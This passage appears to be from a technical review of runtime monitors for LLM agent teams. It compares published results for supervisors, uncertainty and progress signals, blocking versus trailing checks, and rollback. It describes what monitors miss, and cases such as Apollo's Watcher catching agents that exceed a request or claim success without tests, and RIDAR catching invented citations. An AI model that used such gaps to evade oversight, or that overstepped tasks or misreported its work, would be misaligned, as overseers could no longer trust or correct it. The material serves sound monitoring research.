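| 3 | 26 | 5 | 7 | 691,000 | 489,000 |
| All | 165 | 84 | 84 | 528,000 | 371,000 |

Tokens used per success fell from about 1.04 million to 729,000. This is good evidence that the monitor saves tokens on this team, but not that it fixes errors. The equal scores also don't prove that the monitor is harmless. With 165 tasks, the 95% interval around each success rate extends about 8 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

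The token figures include the monitor's own use, which averaged 15.45% of the supervised system's total, or about 57,000 tokens per task. The agents themselves used 40% fewer tokens than before. Token use also became more predictable, and its variance fell by 63% at level 2.

Lin and colleagues also gave each system three attempts at every task. The team solved 102 tasks at least once without the monitor and 104 with it. Mean token use over the three attempts was 26% lower with the monitor, but the saving seems to have varied widely between attempts. If each published mean covers all attempts so far, the second attempt used about 407,000 tokens without the monitor and 408,000 with it, while the third used 573,000 without it and 329,000 with it. The saving on a single run of the benchmark could therefore range from nothing to more than 40%.

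To see what each part contributed, Lin and colleagues switched off one at a time.

| Version | Tasks solved, of 165 | Mean tokens | Mean seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 84 | 528,000 | 234 |
| Full monitor | 84 | 371,000 | 321 |
| Without error correction | 79 | 354,000 | 281 |
| Without guidance | 80 | 364,000 | 272 |
| Without compression | 82 | 444,000 | 236 |

Compression accounts for almost half of the token saving and nearly all of the delay. The full monitor adds 87 seconds (37%) to each task, while the version without compression adds only 2 seconds and still saves 16% of tokens. A developer whose users are waiting for an answer might prefer that version.

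Lin and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that error correction and guidance are necessary for success, but the evidence for this is weak. All three partial monitors solved fewer tasks than the team with no monitor, which would be odd if each part helped by itself. The parts might depend on one another, but chance is a simpler explanation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-Aware Maneuvering*, ran an unchanged agent three times on 109 GAIA questions, and it solved 62, 69 and 70 of them. Differences of two to five tasks are smaller than that eight-question spread.

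How many tokens a monitor can save also depends on the team it supervises. In the same GAIA comparison, AWorld solved 60% of the tasks using 128,000 tokens per task, about a third of what Smolagents used with the monitor. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that token counts make frameworks look more efficient when they leave more of the work to external tools. They chose Smolagents partly because it relies less on such tools, which made the effect of supervision easier to isolate. Even so, a developer whose team uses many tokens should consider changing its design before adding a monitor.

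On five further benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the model, token use fell by between 6% and 24%. Success rates rose slightly on three of them. The largest rise was on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it was only two more problems solved, 11 out of 30 instead of 9. Results fell on the other two. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, success dropped from 85.68% to 84.43% while token use fell by 7%. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, dropped from 81.08 to 79.80 while token use fell by 6%.

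### When removing noise hurts the agents

Lin and colleagues attribute losses like those on MBPP and DROP to compression that removes too much. They found that some apparent noise, such as the HTML structure of a web page and the cues that show where a text breaks off, is useful to agents that alternate between reasoning and acting.

This could happen in the solar run. Suppose a tool returns the first part of a table with a note that more rows follow. If the monitor deletes the note, the searcher may mistake the partial table for the whole and report a total that is too low. If the monitor deletes a column heading, the coder may not know whether the column counts households or panels.

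The compression prompt is meant to prevent such losses. The model must keep headings, lists, links, names, numbers and dates, along with the lines at the top that give the page's address and the agent's position in it. Lin and colleagues tell the model that losing a key fact is worse than compressing too little. The model may remove styling and scripts, including the "class" and "id" attributes in HTML, but these attributes can matter because programs that extract data from web pages often use them to find the right element.

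The danger grows with the length of the observation. In OAgents, single observations sometimes exceeded 200,000 characters, and Lin and colleagues warn that the model may omit or invent details when it compresses so much text. A sensible precaution would be to store the original and let the agent retrieve it to check a doubtful detail, without keeping the full text in its context at every later step.

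### The comparison with AWorld's Guard

Because AWorld has its own Guard agent, two external monitors can be compared on the same team. Lin and colleagues used 30 GAIA tasks, the ten that consumed the most tokens at each level.

| AWorld with | Tasks solved, of 30 | Success rate | Mean tokens per task | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither monitor | 7 | 23.33% | 155,000 | 665,000 |
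| Guard | 9 | 30.00% | 354,000 | 1.18 million |
| SupervisorAgent | 11 | 36.67% | 224,000 | 612,000 |

SupervisorAgent and Guard differ by two solved tasks, which is too few to rank them. A 95% interval around SupervisorAgent's success rate runs from about 22% to 54% and includes both other results. The difference in token use is clearer. SupervisorAgent used 37% fewer tokens than Guard but 45% more than AWorld with neither monitor. The saving on Smolagents evidently depended on how much waste there was to remove, and AWorld had less.

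The test also provides little evidence about the rule-based filter, because Lin and colleagues didn't use it here. They gave AWorld's working agent SupervisorAgent as a tool and changed the agent's instructions to require it to call the tool when gathering information and reviewing its reasoning. A developer who copies the filter can't assume it would produce the same result.

With the filter on Smolagents, the monitor raised the score on these 30 tasks from 12 to 14 and halved token use, from 1.45 million to 721,000 per task. Part of that reduction may come from how Lin and colleagues chose the tasks. If they selected the tasks that used the most tokens in the baseline run, some of those tasks had high token use by chance and would probably have used fewer tokens in any second run.

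Xie and colleagues, who built Guard, report a larger test. They ran an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 109 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, three times for each version of the system. The agent averaged 61% alone and 67% with Guard. The agent decides when to call Guard, typically when it gets stuck in its reasoning. An agent that is confident about a false date therefore has no reason to ask for help, which is a gap much like the one in SupervisorAgent's rules.

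Xie and colleagues then gave Guard a description of the agent's habitual weaknesses. To produce it, they ran the agent on 62 other GAIA problems and had a language model analyze the logs. Such a description might mention that the agent accepts the first search result too readily, or invents code when a search fails. With it, the average rose to 71%. A similar description could help a monitor with fixed rules, because the model could use it to decide which plausible statements to doubt when it is called.

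### Evidence from newer models

Lin and colleagues tested SupervisorAgent on 2025 models, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Three studies of other monitors and supervisors give some idea of what to expect.

The least encouraging result comes from Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model on steps from Smolagents runs to predict whether an agent would fail. It scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure during a run, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On 30 GAIA tasks, agents did worse with every version of the monitor than with no monitor. GLM-4.7's success rate fell from 34% to between 23% and 31%, depending on the version, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 47% to between 12% and 17%.

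Those interventions told the agent that it was likely to fail, but not why. SupervisorAgent's guidance is more specific. For example, it told the search agent to stop paging and gave it something else to search for. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Lin and colleagues' results, but it does show that a monitor can predict failure accurately and still do harm. Developers should test the wording and effect of each intervention as well as the trigger.

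Frequent intervention can be harmful too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* tested a monitor on a team of five agents that answered search questions. The monitor read the task's goal and the messages agents handed to one another, and could add a note or reject a message. With prompting alone, the monitor lowered the team's average F1 score from 42.5 to 41.4 when it intervened at about a quarter of the agents' turns. When it had to intervene at every handoff, the score fell to 35.3 and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1.

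Training reversed the effect, and the scores rose to 46.4 and 47.8. The trained monitor first makes a quick decision about whether to act, and reasons at length only if it decides to act. This is close to the learned filter that Lin and colleagues propose as a next step. However, the study used small models from 2024 and 2025, which may follow bad advice more readily than current models do.

The test with the most recent models is *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its supervisor launches the workers and assigns their tasks, which makes this hierarchical validation, but it also steers them while they work, much as an external monitor would. On 89 command-line tasks, the supervisor raised the success rate from 65.7% to 71.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 66.9% to 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6, compared with the single-agent system it was built on.

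Xiao, Sun and colleagues then read the traces of the successful runs to see how many the supervisor had helped. They counted a run only if the supervisor identified a concrete problem, the worker followed its direction, and the corrected path led to success. By this standard, the supervisor helped in 10.6% of the successes with Kimi-K2.6 and 2.3% with GLM-5.1. For GLM-5.1, that accounts for less than 2 of the 6 points gained. The rest must come from chance or from something other than visible corrections, such as dividing the work between agents with separate records.

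## Detecting confusion and lack of progress

SupervisorAgent's loop trigger counts identical calls, and none of its rules reacts to a fluent false statement. Other monitors use broader signals. Some measure how uncertain an agent is when it makes a choice, on the theory that a confused agent is less certain. Others measure progress, for example by counting new positions in a maze or new sources in a search. Ordinary code can compute these signals at every step, so checking often uses very few extra tokens.

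### Measuring uncertainty from token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a monitor that reads these probabilities at the points where an agent names its choice. In a detective game, for instance, it reads them wherever the agent writes a suspect's number, in its reasoning or in its final action. The monitor uses only the ten most probable tokens because some providers reveal only part of the distribution.

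It computes three statistics from the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

- entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- varentropy: V = Σ pᵢ (−ln pᵢ − H)²
- kurtosis: K = Σ pᵢ (−ln pᵢ − H)⁴ / V²

A token's *surprisal* is −ln p, which is large for improbable tokens. Entropy is the average surprisal, and varentropy is the variance of surprisal. (The published formula for varentropy has an extra minus sign, which must be a misprint because a variance can't be negative.) Kurtosis is high when a few very surprising tokens account for most of that variance.

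Suppose an agent is choosing among four suspects. If it gives one a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.03 + 3 × 0.046, or about 0.17. If it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23, or 1.28. The maximum for four options is 1.39, which occurs when all are equally likely.

| | Confident choice | Unsure choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% |
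| Entropy | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Varentropy | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Kurtosis | 31 | 3.6 |

Varentropy is higher here for the confident choice and falls to zero when all the options are equally likely, so it can't measure doubt by itself. A monitor has to learn from data which combinations of values tend to come before a failure.

Barbi and colleagues estimate the probability that the team will succeed using a ridge classifier, a regression that penalises large coefficients so that it fits less noise. Its inputs are the turn number and the highest value of each chosen statistic within that turn. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate falls below a threshold. The training labels come from finished games, so every turn of a lost game counts as a failure, including the turns before anything went wrong.

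Each model and role gets its own classifier, and the best ones on validation games have little in common. For the agent that makes the accusation, the monitor for Qwen-2.5-72B uses varentropy in a linear formula, while the one for GPT-4o uses entropy in a cubic formula. A developer would have to fit a new monitor for each new model. Each monitor would also be worth comparing with a classifier that uses only the turn number, since a game that has already run long may be more likely to fail whatever the probabilities are.

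### Results in a detective game

Barbi and colleagues created WhoDunitEnv, a game in which agents must identify a culprit among suspects who differ in traits such as hat, mood and hobby. In the asymmetric version, one agent knows the culprit's traits and the other knows the traits of all the suspects. They have 31 turns to combine what they know, and the game ends as soon as the agent who knows the culprit's traits accuses somebody. In the symmetric version, every agent sees all the suspects and knows a few facts about the culprit. On its turn, an agent may share a fact, accuse a suspect or skip.

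When the monitor raises an alarm, the game restarts and the agents try again without the old conversation. The restart happens before the agent's choice takes effect, so the monitor is a blocking check that can stop a wrong accusation. Barbi and colleagues trained the monitors on 210 games, tuned them on 90 validation games and tested them on 180. They also tested random alarms, with a frequency tuned on the validation games, to see whether restarting helps regardless of when it happens.

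The table shows the percentage of asymmetric ten-suspect games that the agents won, averaged over three or four runs of the 180 games. Each of the two agents has its own monitor, so "one reset" means up to one per agent.

| Model | No resets | Random alarms | Monitor, one reset | Monitor, two resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
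| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |

With one reset, the monitor raised the success rate by about 6 points for GPT-4o and by more than 10 for each of the other models. Random alarms added less than 3 points. This is good evidence that the monitor's timing matters, at least in this game. The GPT-4o figure for two resets is doubtful because the published success rates for those runs are higher than the published share of accusations that were correct. That is impossible, since every success is a correct accusation.

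Gains were smaller in the symmetric game, at 4.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.0 for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, and a second reset brought no further gain. Random alarms also came closer to matching the monitor's results in this game. With Qwen, random alarms reached 64.2%, compared with 66.1% for the monitor and 61.5% with no resets.

The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from Llama in asymmetric games with 14 suspects and two resets. The monitor had been trained on games with 10 suspects, and it also produced a gain of 16.5 points in games with 6. It evidently works across different levels of difficulty, but these were all versions of the same game.

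The statistics take almost no computation, but replaying the game adds turns. On average, the monitor multiplied the number of turns by 1.6 with one reset and 1.9 with two in the asymmetric game, and by 1.4 and 1.6 in the symmetric one. For Qwen in the asymmetric game, this works out to 40 turns per success without a monitor, 45 with one reset and 59 with two, compared with 55 for random alarms. A developer would get a higher success rate but use somewhat more turns per success.

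Barbi and colleagues also tried a narrower reset, which repeated only the step of the agent that had set off the alarm and left the conversation in place. With Qwen, success fell to 56.6%, about 3 points lower than with no intervention. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The narrower reset probably didn't help because the agent rereads the same conversation, including any false statement that confused it.

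### What set off the alarms

To find out what had triggered the monitor, Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which it had raised an alarm for Llama. In 48% of them, an agent had shared incorrect information. In 16%, an agent kept asking about the same suspect after receiving the answer. In 8%, an agent had lost track of its role, and in 4%, an agent had failed to recall something another agent had told it. The remaining 24% had no visible cause.

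The first figure is the most interesting, because SupervisorAgent's rules miss errors of this kind. If the solar team's searcher had split its probability between 2019 and 2021 when it gave the subsidy's end date, the entropy at that token would have been high, even though the finished sentence sounds as confident as any other.

However, these are percentages of alarms, not of errors, so they don't measure how many errors the monitor catches. They also aren't compared with turns that raised no alarm, and if incorrect information is common in those turns too, finding it in half of the alarms is weaker evidence that the monitor detects errors. Barbi and colleagues report that 20% of games failed without any alarm. About 40% of games fail when there is no monitor, so the monitor seems to have missed around half of the failures.

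Some of those failures probably involve agents that are confident but wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.2 had to look for young cats in Seattle on a website whose location field already contained "Columbus, OH". When the agent typed the new city, the website added it to the old one. The agent submitted the combined text without checking it, then kept retyping the city in the same way until the run was stopped at step 16. Each typing action was well formed and the agent remained confident, so its token probabilities showed no sign of the problem, although the repetition was obvious in the list of actions.

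An alarm with a high detection rate can still come too late to prevent failures, and its timing can vary by model. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested token-level alarms on responses in which a model falls into a loop. On Mistral, the alarms detected 99% of the failures, but the typical first alarm came after the loop had begun. On Apertus and Llama, it came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began.

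### A shared fishery and programming tasks

Restarting a game is harmless, but most real work has lasting effects. Barbi and colleagues tested a case with such effects in GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from the same lake. In each round, the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss their plans. The remaining fish double in number, up to the original stock, so the agents can fish forever if they leave half. The monitor reads the probabilities wherever an agent mentions an amount. An alarm makes the agents repeat their last discussion but doesn't restore the fish they have already caught.

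With Qwen-1.5-110B, the fish stock lasted the full 12 rounds in 35% of games without the monitor and 55% with it. Barbi and colleagues cite this 20-point gain as their largest, but each percentage comes from only 20 games, so the difference is four games. The 95% intervals are ±20 points for the first figure and ±22 for the second. If the monitor had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in three.

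GPT-4o kept the fish alive in every game, with or without the monitor. With the monitor, its efficiency (the agents' catch as a share of the most they could have taken sustainably) rose from 69% to 76%, but those intervals overlap too. Two older models almost never succeeded at the task, so Barbi and colleagues couldn't train monitors for them. This kind of monitor needs examples of both success and failure, so it can't help a team that always fails.

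The latest version of the study, from July 2025, adds code generation, where Barbi and colleagues report gains of up to 2.5%. Of their three settings, this is the closest to the work developers usually give agents, but the gains are much smaller than in the detective game. This may be because a program has no short list of options like the suspects' numbers, so it is less clear which tokens express the important decision.

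### Scoring progress in a maze

An agent can be sure of every step and still be going round in circles. Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrator*, therefore score what agents do as well as what they write. Their system sends two agents into a maze to find the exit. Each agent sees only the squares around it and repeats a fixed sequence of looking, choosing a direction and marking dead ends. After each step, code computes a score for the agent:

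F = U − C

The idea comes from active inference, the neuroscience theory that living things act to minimise a quantity called free energy. Beckenbauer and colleagues adapt it so that a higher F is better. U is the information the agent is gaining, estimated from the entropy of its messages. C is a penalty that averages five measures of inefficient movement.

| Cost term | Formula | Intended to penalise |
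|---|---|---|
| Movement | 1 − moves ÷ attempted moves | Walking into walls |
| Exploration | 1 − different positions ÷ moves | Covering old ground |
| Backtracking | Backtracking ratio + 1.5 × oscillation penalty | Turning back |
| Dead ends | 1 − dead-end revisits ÷ moves | Returning to dead ends |
| Oscillation | 1 − different recent positions ÷ recent moves | Going to and fro |

The dead-end term has the wrong sign. It gives a penalty of 1 to an agent that never returns to a dead end, but only 0.5 to an agent half of whose moves lead back into dead ends, so it rewards the behaviour it is meant to discourage. It also cancels the exploration term, because each return to a dead end reaches no new position, which raises the exploration penalty by exactly as much as the dead-end penalty falls. Removing "1 −" from the dead-end term would correct it.

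U has a similar problem. The published formula defines it as minus the entropy, so U can never be above zero, but the system classes an agent as exploring well only if U is greater than 0.6, which no agent could achieve. Beckenbauer and colleagues describe high uncertainty as a sign of productive learning, so the program probably uses the entropy without the minus sign.

On that reading, high entropy is a warning sign for Barbi and colleagues but a sign of useful exploration for Beckenbauer and colleagues. Either can be right, because a detective about to end the game should be sure, while an explorer at a new junction has good reason to be undecided. A developer therefore can't assume that an unsure agent is in trouble without considering what it is doing at that moment.

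The system sorts agents into four groups by whether U is above 0.6 and whether C is above 0.4, and adjusts a set of weights accordingly. For example, an agent that explores a lot but moves inefficiently gets more weight on efficiency. Code turns the weights into a score for each direction and adds the scores to the agent's next prompt. The prompt also lists unexplored openings, the agent's recent positions, and junctions its teammate has explored. If the agent's current position appears more than twice in its recent path, the prompt includes an instruction to call a tool that finds the shortest way back to an unexplored opening.

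The full system adds an *orchestration node*, a language model that watches both agents. It can remove mistaken dead-end markings, name areas that need exploring, and send each agent a short instruction. It also divides the unexplored areas between the agents, which makes it a lead agent that checks its workers. The score alone is an external monitor.

### Where the gain in the mazes came from

Each run allowed 2.5 steps per square of the maze, or 810 steps for a medium maze of 18 by 18 squares. The hard mazes were 25 by 25 squares. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent found the exit.

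| Maze and model | No score or node | Score only | Score and node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, GPT-4.1-nano | 10 of 33 (30%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Medium, GPT-5-nano | 0 of 11 (0%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Hard, GPT-4.1-nano | Not tested | 22 of 26 (85%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| Hard, GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Beckenbauer and colleagues highlight success rates of 100% on medium mazes and 76.67% on hard ones, compared with a baseline of 11%. But 11% doesn't match any of the baseline results, which are 30% and 0% on medium mazes and 32% and 0% on easy ones. There is no baseline for the hard mazes, so the size of any improvement there is unknown.

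Most of the measured gain came from adding the score. Adding the orchestration node as well raised success from 72% to 100% in one of the four comparisons, made a smaller difference in two, and appeared to lower success in the fourth. Across all four, the agents found the exit in 74% of runs with only the score and 82% with both, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1-nano with only the score also did better on hard mazes than on medium ones, which suggests that these figures can vary a lot by chance.

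The whole gain should not be credited to monitoring. Beckenbauer and colleagues describe the baseline as a single agent, while the full system has two, and a run succeeds if either finds the exit. The scored agents also receive recommended directions and lists of unexplored openings, which amount to a map and a route planner. Each agent learns about the other's dead ends through the orchestration node, which serves as a shared memory. Two agents with a shared map might do just as well without being scored. To separate these effects, an experiment would need one version with the map but no score, and another in which the node shares information but gives no advice.

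The thresholds may also make the results look better than they are. Beckenbauer and colleagues chose 0.6 and 0.4 by trying several values on medium and hard mazes, with three runs for each setting. They generated only five mazes of each difficulty, so they probably tuned the system on the same mazes they used to test it.

### Early warnings from an event log

Counting positions is easy in a maze, but research has no grid. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, looked for substitutes in the event log of a team with an orchestrator, a search agent and an agent that runs code. They ran it on the same 165 GAIA tasks that Lin and colleagues used for SupervisorAgent, with at most eight orchestrator steps per task. Their system issues a warning in situations such as these:

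- the orchestrator repeats an action or alternates between the same two
- several steps in a row bring no new web addresses or extracted facts
- tools fail repeatedly, or code runs without producing usable output
- the team is using up its token budget and learning little.

In one run, the orchestrator searched twice for the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem and then kept reopening the same few web pages. The warnings came from this repetition. Every tool call succeeded, so a rule triggered only by errors would have missed the problem.

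The team produced an answer that the orchestrator marked as usable in 98 runs and failed to do so in 67. Of the 67 failed runs, 56 (84%) had received at least one warning. The published totals imply that 27 of the 98 usable runs (28%) had too, so about a third of the warned runs still produced a usable answer. In one of these, the code agent failed three times, but the team had already found good evidence and answered without that agent.

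But a usable answer can still be wrong. When Li and colleagues had a language model grade 30 of the usable answers, it judged only 12 to be right, so some of the 27 warnings that look false may have pointed to real problems. The 84% catch rate applies only to runs that ended without an answer. In another published case, the team gave an answer with almost no support in the pages it had read, and its log contained no tool errors. The solar team's wrong date would go unnoticed in the same way.

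The catch rate may also look better than it should because the system ends some runs for repeated actions, as it did with the poem, and then counts them as failures. In those runs, the loop warning and the failure are nearly the same event.

In the 56 failed runs with a warning, the team used an average of 58.1% of its tokens after the first warning, so stopping at that point could have saved at most that share. The same rule would have discarded the 27 usable answers, so Li and colleagues recommend treating a warning as a reason to redirect the team rather than to stop it automatically.

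They tried this policy on ten tasks of medium difficulty. After a loop warning, the orchestrator had to vary its search, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 62% of runs at that level without the policy. In failed runs, the share of tokens spent after the first warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% figure comes from a single run. The pilot is far too small to show that the policy helps, though it does show that the policy can operate.

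### What each signal requires

| | Token uncertainty | Maze score | Log warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the agents | Probabilities of the tokens that name a choice | Positions and moves, with token probabilities for U | A structured record of actions and results |
| Training labels | Outcomes of several hundred runs | None, but thresholds need tuning | None, but rules need thresholds |
| Measure of progress | None | New positions in the maze | New sources and extracted facts |
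| Main blind spot | Confident mistakes | Work that has no map | False statements that look like new information |

Token probabilities are the hardest requirement to work around, because a developer can't compute them if the model's provider doesn't supply them. Even with the probabilities, someone has to decide which tokens matter. This is simple when the agent picks a suspect's number, but harder in the solar run, where the choice might be a year, a search term or the name of a colleague to ask.

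Training labels are cheap to produce in a game, because the program stores the culprit's identity. Running 180 games with GPT-4o took about an hour and cost Barbi and colleagues around $30. For research reports, a person might have to grade each of the 300 runs that the monitors needed for training and tuning, and would have to repeat the work after a change of model. Barbi and colleagues suggest that a monitor could instead learn while the system is in use, but the agents would keep failing while it learned.

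A measure of progress needs no labels, but it has to fit the task. For the solar team's searcher, a developer could count how many of the last five tool results contained a figure that the team didn't already have. That count would probably drop to zero during the eight page commands from step 14 to step 21, so the monitor would detect the lack of progress even though every page was different. The same rule would raise false alarms on useful repetition like Kimi-K2's, where an unchanged reading can be a good sign.

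Progress warnings are the natural place to start because the log already exists. Uncertainty is worth adding as a signal when agents choose from a short list and a wrong choice is hard to undo, as with an accusation that ends the game. Neither signal helps much to detect the searcher's departure from its role at step 31. Only 8% of the alarms that Barbi and colleagues read involved a lost role, and a new outline for the report would look like progress in the log.

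## Choosing when to intervene and how to recover

Suppose that at step 10 of the solar run, the coder drops every household in one region while cleaning the data. A checker can detect the mistake, but it takes as long as four of the team's steps. With a blocking check, the team waits for the result before starting step 11 and repeats only step 10. With a parallel check, the team keeps working, learns of the mistake after step 14 and repeats steps 10 to 14.

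If a check takes as long as four steps, an error delays the team equally whether the check is blocking or parallel, because the team either waits for the result or discards the four steps it took in the meantime. But a blocking check also delays the team after every sound step, so checking every step of a 40-step run would add the time of 160 steps. A parallel check causes no delay when the work is sound. After an error, it wastes the tokens used for the four extra steps, and any effects those steps had on the outside world have already happened. A periodic review, which reads the whole trace at intervals, can leave an error in place for longer.

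| | Blocking check | Parallel check | Review after step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team learns of the error | Before step 11 | After step 14 | After step 20 |
| Steps to repeat | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Wait after a sound step | Four steps' time | None | None, except at a review |
| Changes based on the bad data | None | Any made in steps 11 to 14 | Any made in steps 11 to 20 |

Catch rates don't measure these delays. *StepShield* (2026), which evaluates monitors for rogue agents, therefore also measures how many steps passed, on average, between the first bad step and the alarm, and the share of detected runs in which the alarm came within a set number of steps. A monitor that catches 60% of bad runs, but only half of those in time, is useful in 30% of bad runs.

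Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, estimate when it is worth running ahead of a check. If m is the share of checks that leave the output as it was, the expected waste is

(1 − m) × the cost of the steps run ahead, including their own checks

Running four steps ahead wastes an average of 0.8 steps when m is 80% and 3.6 steps when m is 10%. Waiting is usually better when m is that low. Ro and colleagues found that m was commonly above 60% to 80% for instructions, code and mathematics, but as low as 10% for some checkers on tasks that used tools. With agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, running ahead cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks.

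They also planted faults in more than 100 workflows to find out which steps most need a check. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most damaging. Of the remaining steps, those that combined several inputs were the most vulnerable. For the solar team, the first priority would be to check the final draft, then the initial plan, then the step where the coder merges the searcher's figures.

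### Actions that can and cannot be undone

Rolling back an agent's own record is easy, because the system only has to delete the text after a certain point. Changes to the outside world are harder to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes.

| Class | Example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a web page | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete the file |
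| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Send a correction, cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | Impossible, or too costly |

If steps 11 to 14 of the solar run only read pages and create files, the team loses little more than tokens when the alarm comes after step 14. If the coder emailed a chart to the user at step 12, the team also has to send a correction. If the coder deleted the only copy of the original data, the team can't recover it.

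When a user changes the instructions during a run, the system built by Zhai and colleagues goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and keeps everything earlier. In tests with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this matched the quality of a complete restart while discarding about one-fifteenth as many steps. After an error, the system would sometimes have to go back further. For example, if the searcher's false date stayed in the record, the team could use it again.

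A restored agent may also repeat an action that has already taken effect, because the rollback has deleted its record of that action. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that this can happen even with payments. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by attaching a key to each request, but a language model writes the request again after a rollback, and the new version may not match the old key. A developer therefore needs a log of external actions that survives the rollback. Few published designs deal with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

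One solution is to let agents read freely but hold any action that changes something until a checker approves it. *interwhen* (2026) checks a model's reasoning in parallel and, if it finds an error, discards everything written since the check began. But it blocks write calls to tools until the check is complete.

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) has a weaker model carry out a series of reads and stop at the first action that would change something. A stronger model then reviews the series, accepts the steps before the first mistake and discards the rest. If the weaker model reaches the step limit after only reading, the system accepts its steps without review. A misread date could therefore enter the history, although the stronger model might notice it at its next review.

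### Apollo Research's two kinds of monitor

*Watcher*, a product of the safety lab Apollo Research, makes a similar distinction for coding agents. Its *blocking monitors* examine single tool calls that could cause irreversible harm, such as deleting files, exposing passwords or publishing code without permission. Its *trailing monitors* periodically read a stretch of the session and look for patterns, such as work that goes beyond the request or claims of success without any tests. Apollo's claims about Watcher's performance need independent testing because Apollo is describing its own product.

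To limit delays, the blocking monitors work in stages. Fixed rules decide the easy cases. A small, fast model given only the user's last message handles the next group, and a larger model given more of the transcript examines what remains. A person decides the few cases still in doubt. Apollo Research says that most safe actions pass in under two seconds and that the total overhead is typically 1% to 5%.

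The trailing monitors score nine kinds of failure from 1 to 10, and can insert a suggestion into the agent's context when a score is too high. In Apollo Research's example, an agent asked to fix a login bug starts rewriting other parts of the program, and the monitor reminds it of the request. Apollo Research reports that agents generally follow such suggestions, though this depends on the model and on how far the agent has already gone wrong. It gives no catch rate or false alarm rate for either kind of monitor.

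In the solar run, a blocking monitor could stop the coder from deleting its data, which SupervisorAgent cannot do. The blocking monitor would probably allow the searcher's false date, because reporting a date is harmless in itself. A trailing monitor would have a better chance of noticing that the date was false if its window included the original page.

### What a later review can still find

Periodic review gives the monitor more evidence. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents that carry out research projects, often over hundreds of tool calls. The monitor reads the growing trace in windows and looks for violations of research integrity, such as invented citations or methods tuned on test data. It sends feedback at the agent's next available interaction.

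Some violations appear only in the final report, when the agent has no steps left to correct them. Siow and colleagues therefore added a *completion barrier*. When the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open until the monitor has read the remaining steps and the agent has had a chance to fix any problems. The system limits how long this can take and how many rounds it can run.

In 60 pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 without the monitor to 9.4 with it. Siow and colleagues counted the violations with a separate audit of the finished traces. On other runs, this audit had agreed well with human experts (F1 of 85%). But its first pass used the same model and checklist as the live monitor, so the count may miss problems that neither the audit nor the monitor can detect.

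In eight pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those monitored runs and found that the live monitor had missed 85% of them, partly because some became apparent only from the complete trace. For another 10%, the time limit at the barrier expired before the feedback reached the agent. A full audit at the end is therefore useful even when a monitor has covered the whole run.

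Late checks can still help because errors often occur long before they cause visible trouble. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

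In 31% of the runs, a problem was flagged but no response removed the faulty information or plan. The sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so this doesn't show that recovery rarely works. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. These counts are approximate, because Claude rated its confidence as high for well under half of its annotations.

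### COCO: rollback with a diagnosis

A restored agent needs new information if it is to avoid repeating its mistake. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, provide this information in four stages:

1. Before a monitored agent acts, COCO saves a *checkpoint* containing the agent's state and instructions.
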